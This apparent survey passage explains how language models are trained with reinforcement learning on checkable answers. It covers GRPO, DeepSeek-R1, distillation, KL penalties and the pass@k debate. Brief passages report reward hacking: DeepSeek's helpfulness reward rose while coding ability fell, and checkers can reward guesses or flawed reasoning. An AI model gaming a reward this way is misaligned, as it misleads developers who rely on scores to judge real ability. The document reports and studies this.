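How well the penalty works now matters less for language models trained on checkable answers, because many published recipes no longer use it to keep the policy close to the base model. DeepSeek-R1's training did include the penalty, as Dymetman notes, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set its coefficient to zero in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They reasoned that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computing needed to run the reference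 model.

*Olmo 3* (December 2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, described leaving out the KL penalty as common practice. It said that this allowed less restricted updates and did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. These reasons concern performance and don't address whether the model would still avoid things that people would refuse to do. A rule-based checker can also have loopholes of its own.

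Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, note that DeepSeek and some other developers keep a KL penalty but reset its reference model during training. They explain that a penalty fixed to the base model has to be weak, because getting within ε of the maximum reward requires a coefficient β no larger than roughly ε. At β = 0.01, always taking an action that the base model would take one time in a million incurs a penalty of only 0.14, when the maximum reward is 1.

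They also prove that a fixed penalty can fail to preserve skills. In their example, the base model finds the best answer at least once in six tries on average, but training makes that answer extremely rare even as the average reward rises. The penalty strongly opposes this change only after most of the loss has occurred. Frequently resetting the reference policy allows a stronger penalty at each stage and avoids the collapse. But after the first reset, the reference is a policy that rewards have already changed, so the penalty measures distance from the previous stage's policy, not from human behaviour.

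In small experiments that trained networks from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare. The term stabilised training by keeping the policy close to the version that had generated the latest data. The experiments involved no human demonstrators, so they don't show whether a KL penalty preserves human-like conduct.

The published recipes come mainly from developers of open models. *DAPO* (2025) states that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models, so the leading closed laboratories may use different methods.

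*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence for a purpose far from its original one. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model, on text that model had written, to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. The formula is familiar, but the model now learns to imitate other models that learned from rewards.

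## Language models trained on checkable answers, 2024 to 2025

Participants in the early 2024 debate over light reinforcement learning assumed that language models would keep learning mostly by imitation. Within a year, developers were running reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on problems whose answers a program can check. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Small models trained to imitate the answers of its successor, R1, did better than a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning.

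### Checked answers instead of human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which answers they prefer. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) that ratings are expensive to collect, and that raters may disagree or lack the expertise to judge a hard answer. Training against a reward model can also lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek trained a model to score well on helpfulness, the score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

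Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its final answer in a set format, and the program returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests.

Three projects in 2024 prepared the way:

- In February, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the training algorithm that most later work adopted. It still used a learned reward model, and its gains were modest. A model that had already imitated 776,000 worked solutions went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.
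- In September, OpenAI released o1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Later papers, such as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), count o1 among RLVR's successes.
- In November, *Tulu 3* (2024) gave RLVR its name. Its developers applied the method at the end of training, after fine-tuning on human preferences, to mathematics and to instructions that a program can verify.

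Checkers also reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, and a model that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, so this version of the method did not extend to most research-level mathematics.

### One step of group relative policy optimisation

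The algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* is GRPO. One step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

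Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The rarer the success, the harder training pushes each correct answer:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
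|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, much as AlphaGo's training rewarded every move of a won game. If a solution includes a mistake and then corrects it, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

The full objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that wrote it. For a correct answer, the objective stops increasing once this ratio passes 1 + ε, which limits how much a single lucky group can change the policy. Developers choose very different values of ε. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization* uses 0.28, while DeepSeek used 10 in R1's first reinforcement stage because a low limit cut off the learning signal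 for many tokens.

Proximal policy optimisation, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the policy, and its estimates are difficult to make when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO does not need such a network because it compares finished answers with each other.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups that contain both. Larger groups help somewhat. With 16 answers per problem, the number DeepSeek used, 81% of groups contain at least one correct answer if the model solves the problem 10% of the time. This drops to 15% of groups at a success rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%.

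For reinforcement learning to work, the pretrained model must already succeed sometimes. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they did not improve meaningfully on its main mathematics test. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the same test, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

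### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025 along with a preprint. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a new version of the preprint, appeared in *Nature* that September.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, a second round of behaviour cloning on selected questions and answers that developers normally run after pretraining. The company prompted the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and the reward combined a score for a correct answer with one for following that format.

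Training took 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the *Nature* version of the paper. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Some models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improve at single attempts but not at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) describe the resulting dispute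 over what the method adds.

R1-Zero's second stage used no human worked solutions, but its base model had already learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits this pretraining with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Despite its name, R1-Zero therefore differs from AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games.

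### Comparison with human contestants

The *Nature* version reports that R1-Zero scored well above the average of all human contestants on the 2024 AIME. It also reports that the finished R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 on the 2025 exam, compared with 6.2 for human contestants.

The 2025 result is also more reliable evidence, because the 2025 problems came out after R1's training. The 2024 problems were already public when DeepSeek collected the base model's training text, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test problems, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases.

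Beating the average contestant is the weakest sense in which a model can surpass human demonstrators. Students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad by their combined score on AIME and an easier exam. R1 scored 256.7, just above the threshold of 251.5, which is about as well as the weakest students who qualify. The base model's training data surely included mathematics written by many people who are better than that. In Codeforces programming contests, R1-Zero ranked above 80.4% of human participants and R1 above 96.3%.

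### Longer answers in two languages

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although nothing in the reward favoured length. The model eventually wrote hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and answer length jumped.

The model used much of the extra space to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Longer answers would contain more of these words anyway, but "wait" also followed a distinct pattern, hardly appearing early in training, turning up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and becoming common after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and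 started again from the original problem.

The longer reasoning seems to help because later steps can build on earlier ones. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers more directly, solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem did not close the gap. It raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because each attempt started from scratch.

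R1-Zero's reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that the switching happened because the base model had learned from text in both languages. The reward did not depend on readability, so training did nothing to preserve it. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixing gradually got worse during training. Adding a reward for the proportion of words in the right language stopped the mixing but made the model slightly worse at coding.

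R1-Zero's switching between languages in the middle of a written solution is a small example of rewards pulling a model away from human habits, since people rarely do this. The switching did no harm beyond confusing readers, but R1-Zero's weak KL penalty did not prevent it.

### Why R1 went back to imitation

DeepSeek wanted a model that people would find pleasant to use, and R1-Zero was poor at following instructions as well as hard to read. For R1 the company returned to the base model and alternated between imitation and rewards:

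1. The base model imitated a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which DeepSeek calls the cold start.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
3. DeepSeek sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, and used about 600,000 of them for another round of imitation, along with 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks.
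4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that rewards from a learned model come in the last stage because they become feasible once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

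The table gives scores after each stage on AIME, on the Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO) and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After the first reinforcement stage | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| After the second round of imitation | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
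| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

R1 started from the base model, not from R1-Zero. Its cold start, which used only imitation of a few thousand examples, raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. The cold start is usually compared with R1-Zero instead and described as a step down.

R1-Zero produced most of the reasoning in those examples. DeepSeek had it solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote the rest to match. DeepSeek warns that the lively first-person style of R1's reasoning reflects this design and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence.

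### Whether human solutions restrict exploration

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model. It argued that a model that copies human reasoning can't be expected to find better methods that people don't use. It also argued that written solutions are poor training data because people leave out the failed attempts, doubts and checks that led to them. A model trained on polished solutions may rarely check for errors, so reinforcement learning has few examples of successful checking to reward.

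The second part fits what happened to R1-Zero, whose accuracy rose as it learned to check and revise. But settling the matter would require training one copy of the base model on human solutions, leaving another copy alone, and giving both the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not run that experiment. DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model and received conventional fine-tuning. It scored only 39.2% on AIME, but it did not go through R1-Zero's long reinforcement stage.

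R1, which restored the imitation stage, scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but much lower on the Chinese olympiad, and lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). R1-Zero had trained with a higher limit on answer length, which may account for some of the difference. Because most of the examples R1 imitated came from R1-Zero, the comparison also doesn't measure the effect of imitating human solutions.

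Silver and colleagues had raised the same worry about training on human games in Go, where a program trained without them became the strongest player. Nobody has shown that a language model can become useful without training on human text. The open question is only whether training on more human examples after pretraining does more harm than good.

### Small models that copied R1

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to train six smaller models by imitation alone, a practice known as distillation. The six were existing open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter base model behind one of them directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

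| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The imitator won on every test. Even the student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times as high as GPT-4o.

Exploration probably explains much of the gap, because R1's outputs contain lines of reasoning that the smaller model would seldom produce on its own. These outputs also carry far more information than a reward does. They average about 5,400 tokens, and cloning learns from every token, while GRPO learns from a single right-or-wrong reward at the end of each answer.

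Distillation still depends on reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek first had to use it to train R1. The 32-billion-parameter student also scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Imitation can also do worse than reinforcement learning when the demonstrations are less informative. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. Imitating worked solutions gave an average accuracy of 34.4% on five tests, and GRPO gave 39.3%. The answers from the model trained by imitation averaged only 518 tokens, a tenth as long as the examples in DeepSeek's data, so it had probably not learned to reason at length as the models distilled from R1 did.

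The two kinds of training also seem to change a network differently. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang looked for attention heads that became active only after training. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. Imitating reasoning activated many new heads, and most of them stayed active. GRPO activated relatively few, and many of those became inactive again as the reward rose and fell. The function of the new heads is less clear. Switching off a handful of them lowered the AIME 2024 score of R1's smallest student from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

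### When the demonstrators are machines

R1's students trained only by imitation, using the behaviour cloning loss and no rewards, yet the 32-billion-parameter student far outscored DeepSeek-V3, a model about 20 times its size. If imitation limits ability, the limit depends on the demonstrator, and R1 had learned from rewards. Knowing that a developer trained a model only by imitation is therefore little help in judging its capability. It is also little help in judging its conduct, since a student can pick up whatever habits its teacher acquired from rewards.

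A base model trained on the recent web partly imitates other AI systems, not just people. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text to the pretraining data of V3-Base, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. This was one reason for the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have learned long reasoning from o1's outputs.

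A model can also learn by imitating its own outputs. AlphaGo Zero improved by imitating the moves its search selected. DeepSeek tried a similar search for language but could not make it work for training, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and it was hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. Filtering was a workable substitute. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, DeepSeek can keep only the correct solutions and use them for the next round of imitation.

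### How the recipe had changed by 2026

R1 set the pattern for much of the later work. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential". Later recipes kept the checker and the comparison within groups, but many dropped the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* also dropped the format reward, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

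Developers have also changed the training that comes before reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats mid-training as a separate stage, in which the model continues next-token prediction on text chosen to prepare it for reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model then produces more correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

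Other work uses machine demonstrators during the reinforcement stage. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization* first trains a model with RLVR, then starts again from the same base model and uses the first one as a guide. In each group of 16 answers, the new model writes 15 alone. In the remaining one, the guide steps in wherever the new model gives a token a much higher probability than the guide does. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.01, for example, the method may discard the token and let the guide choose another. The guided answer counts only if it is correct, and the guidance ends after 60 steps. In tests on models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, this improved accuracy and reduced the exploration needed.

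In *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), different models exchange their attempts during RLVR, so that each can learn from answers it did not generate. DeepSeek-V4's training reverses the order used for R1 and ends with imitation of its specialist models, which were trained with reinforcement learning.

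## Whether reinforcement adds abilities or brings out old ones, 2025 to 2026

RLVR made R1-Zero about five times as accurate as its base model on the 2024 AIME. The model may have learned to solve problems that the base model couldn't, or training may only have made it reliable on problems that the base model mostly could already solve occasionally. In the second case, imitation would still determine which problems a model can solve at all, and a version of the ability cap would remain after reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried to find out which explanation is right by giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

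### How pass@k curves cross

The usual measure is pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its problems. Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single answer to a problem is correct, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k answers from the n would include a correct one. The formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 46%.

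A model's pass@1 can improve while its pass@256 gets worse. This happens, for example, if a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@69 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 15% | 50% | 92% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The curves cross at 69 attempts. The trained model does far better when each question is asked once, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model could. Researchers call this pattern "sharpening".

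### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether base models overtake RLVR-trained models when both get more attempts per problem. They used mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and image questions.

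The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on other problems from that collection and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
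| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Most of the loss at high k therefore came from continued training. The loss did not occur on MATH-500, where all six reinforcement learning algorithms tested finished slightly above the base model at pass@256.

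Yue and colleagues then checked which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of those.

They also used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, where p is the probability the base model gives each token. The trained model's answers scored about as low as the base model's most typical ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers only two problems and because an average can hide an improbable token. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million,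 it raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that answer.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. However, in their tests a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, trained only by imitation, stayed well above its base model along the whole curve, so by this measure imitating a stronger teacher does add ability.

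### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Given many attempts, a model can also get a problem right by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a later version of R1, to judge each one several times. They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that the *DAPO* project had trained from it.

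On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out too late to be in the base model's pretraining data. On MATH-500 and another competition set, the difference was small because the base model could solve most problems properly within a few tries. Training did not improve results on Minerva, probably because it has many physics problems and free-form answers, while *DAPO* had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

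The researchers also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in a fifth of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, a soundly reasoned attempt has an expected advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The effect was incomplete when Wen and colleagues repeated the *DAPO* training. The model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

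Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Among the hardest AIME problems, they found one for 5 out of 6. They also pointed out that guessing can hardly explain the programming results, since a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck.

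The two findings are compatible, because a base model can reach most of its correct answers by bad reasoning and still occasionally produce a sound solution. Wen and colleagues show that many of the base model's late successes on new, hard problems came from flawed reasoning. When these are excluded, it does not overtake the trained model on those problems within 1,024 attempts. This doesn't show that the trained model's reasoning is new, since reweighting can also make sound reasoning more common and flawed reasoning rarer. Another weakness is that the judge had learned to reason by imitating R1, so it may have been more likely to accept solutions written in a similar style.

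### Why training loses problems

A falling pass@256 does not prove that a model has learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that the training objective can barely raise it. Developers typically sample eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would all fail about once in 700 trillion tries. Making the success more frequent can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on one way of solving the problem and disturb what the network does elsewhere.

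Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

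Standard GRPO learns nothing from problems where all eight sampled answers are wrong, yet these are the problems that could raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, even when all eight were wrong. This makes the model's usual mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including correct solutions it had not yet sampled. Training on these problems alone raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A more refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On two larger benchmarks the method only matched the base model.

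*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage in problems that the base model solves only through repeated sampling. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so training rarely reinforces the skill, while updates from other problems keep changing the network. VPT's Minecraft agent probably lost its ability to smelt iron in much the same way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* proposes holding the model to its original behaviour on problems it rarely solves and letting it change freely on the rest.

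In Yue and colleagues' test, an ordinary KL penalty, applied everywhere with a weight of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's didn't restore its ability to solve the lost problems, so a lack of variety explains only part of the loss.

### Problems that become solvable

Several projects have changed the training to see whether a model can learn to solve new problems faster than it loses the ability to solve others. ProRL, a 2025 project by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, for more than 2,000 steps, over four times as long as Yue and colleagues' longest run. The tasks were also more varied, covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty with periodic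 resets kept the run stable. Single-attempt accuracy rose by about 15 points in mathematics and by about 55 on logic puzzles, which the starting model had rarely solved.

The NVIDIA researchers reported that on some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. But their published curves stop at 256 attempts, which is too few to distinguish a task the starting model cannot solve from one it would solve once in 10,000 tries. On other tasks, they too saw pass@k fall. They suspected that earlier studies had found no new abilities because the models in those studies were trained in a single subject and for too short a time.

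*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests a different reason. The researchers saw sharpening when they had a model imitate worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. They think the first model had nothing left to discover after seeing the solutions. But 32 attempts may be too few to reach a crossing, and Yue and colleagues found crossings in mathematics even in models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

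The largest gains come from a method that mixes the two kinds of training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated three steps three times:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to see how many attempts the model needs.
2. Pick 10 problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it just fails to solve in 256, and train it to imitate a teacher's solutions to these 20.
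3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points compared with the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 test problems, and 226 of these became solvable.

Chance would move some problems across that line. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and might then succeed when tested again. But chance should move about as many problems in the other direction. Judging by the totals, only 38 problems went from solvable to unsolved, so chance doesn't explain most of the movement.

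It is less clear that all of the improvement is in reasoning. One of the five starting models was the distilled model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition mathematics. In Cai and colleagues' tests, its single-attempt accuracy was zero on the 2024 AIME and 15.2% on MATH-500, although DeepSeek had measured 28.9% on that AIME for a much smaller model distilled from R1. Most likely, the tests cut its long answers short or could not parse their format. If so, some of the 226 problems may have become solvable because the model learned to finish within the length limit or to put its answer in the expected format. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. The base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer anywhere in the response.

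The curriculum results also can't show what rewards do without a teacher, because the model learned the reasoning it lacked by imitating the teacher's solutions. Reinforcement learning made that reasoning dependable. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning is a practical way past a base model's limits.

### Twenty steps in a row

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about three million years at a million attempts per second. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 36% of the time.

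No pass@k measurement would show that the base model could solve this problem, yet training taught it no new steps. In 2026, sceptics of ProRL's claim argued that raising the success rate on familiar steps from 10% to 95% is a large improvement but hardly creates a solution path that was absent from the base model.

A model could not learn this through RLVR from the 20-step problem, since no attempt would earn a reward. It would have to learn the steps from shorter problems, where success is common enough to reinforce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether that works in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They generated exercises in four algebraic systems, including a cipher-coded number line and the rotations of a Rubik's Cube, so that models could not recall the answers from pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation exercises, then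 tested them on 800 that needed two to five operations.

The original models had failed some test problems 128 times in a row. The trained models, which had never practised combining operations, could solve 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Success on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Some models, particularly the Llama and Gemma ones, got worse at single operations they had mastered before training.

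Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because they define a capability by whether the model can solve the problem within a realistic number of attempts. In their illustration, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves 0.24% of five-step problems, and one that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 17%. But the untrained model would still find a solution within 1,000 attempts about nine times out of ten, so whether the capability is new depends on where one sets the limit. In the 20-step case, the answer would be the same under any practical limit.

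*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internal representations instead of counting attempts. It concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This supports the view that training reuses existing mechanisms, but it doesn't establish a limit on what those mechanisms can achieve when every step becomes more reliable.

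For some uses the distinction hardly matters. If a developer has a reliable checker and attempts take little compute, they can sample a base model hundreds of times and keep whatever passes. When Yue and colleagues tested models on Omni-MATH, the base model solved 69.1% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the fully trained model solved 28.3% with one. Most users have no checker, though, and can't tell which of 256 answers is right. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the correct one appears 1% of the time. An agent that acts in the world often gets only one attempt.

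The distinction matters more for predicting what a model will be able to do after training. Testing can show that the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts. A problem it would solve once in 10²⁰ attempts looks impossible, but may become routine if the training problems include easier ones that use the same steps. The trained model may therefore solve problems that the base model never solved in testing, even if training only strengthens steps learned through imitation.

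### How much information a reward carries

A different argument for the dominance of imitation is that a model can learn far more from each token in pretraining than in RLVR. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the two in bits. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the model can already predict much of the text, so for most of pretraining the next token conveys about 3 bits. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether the answer was right, which is at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take a million tokens, it is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

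Even one bit per attempt is optimistic, because a result conveys a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, a result conveys an average of 0.08 bits, since most attempts are failures that were already expected.

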